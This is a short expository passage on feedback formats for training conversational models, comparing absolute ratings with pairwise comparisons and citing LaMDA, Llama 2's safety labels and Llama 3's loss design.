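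A feedback system can work without comparisons. Bai and colleagues note that Google's LaMDA, an early conversational model, learned from absolute ratings. Many applications now collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, and some training methods can use these labels directly. These examples don't show that ratings are better than comparisons.

Developers' published tests are better evidence of a feedback format's value than its popularity. Llama 2's safety labels added information that comparisons lacked. Meta dropped the margin term from Llama 3's loss, which suggests that using degrees of preference in the loss helps little once there are enough comparisons, though Meta gave no figures and kept paying annotators to record those degrees.
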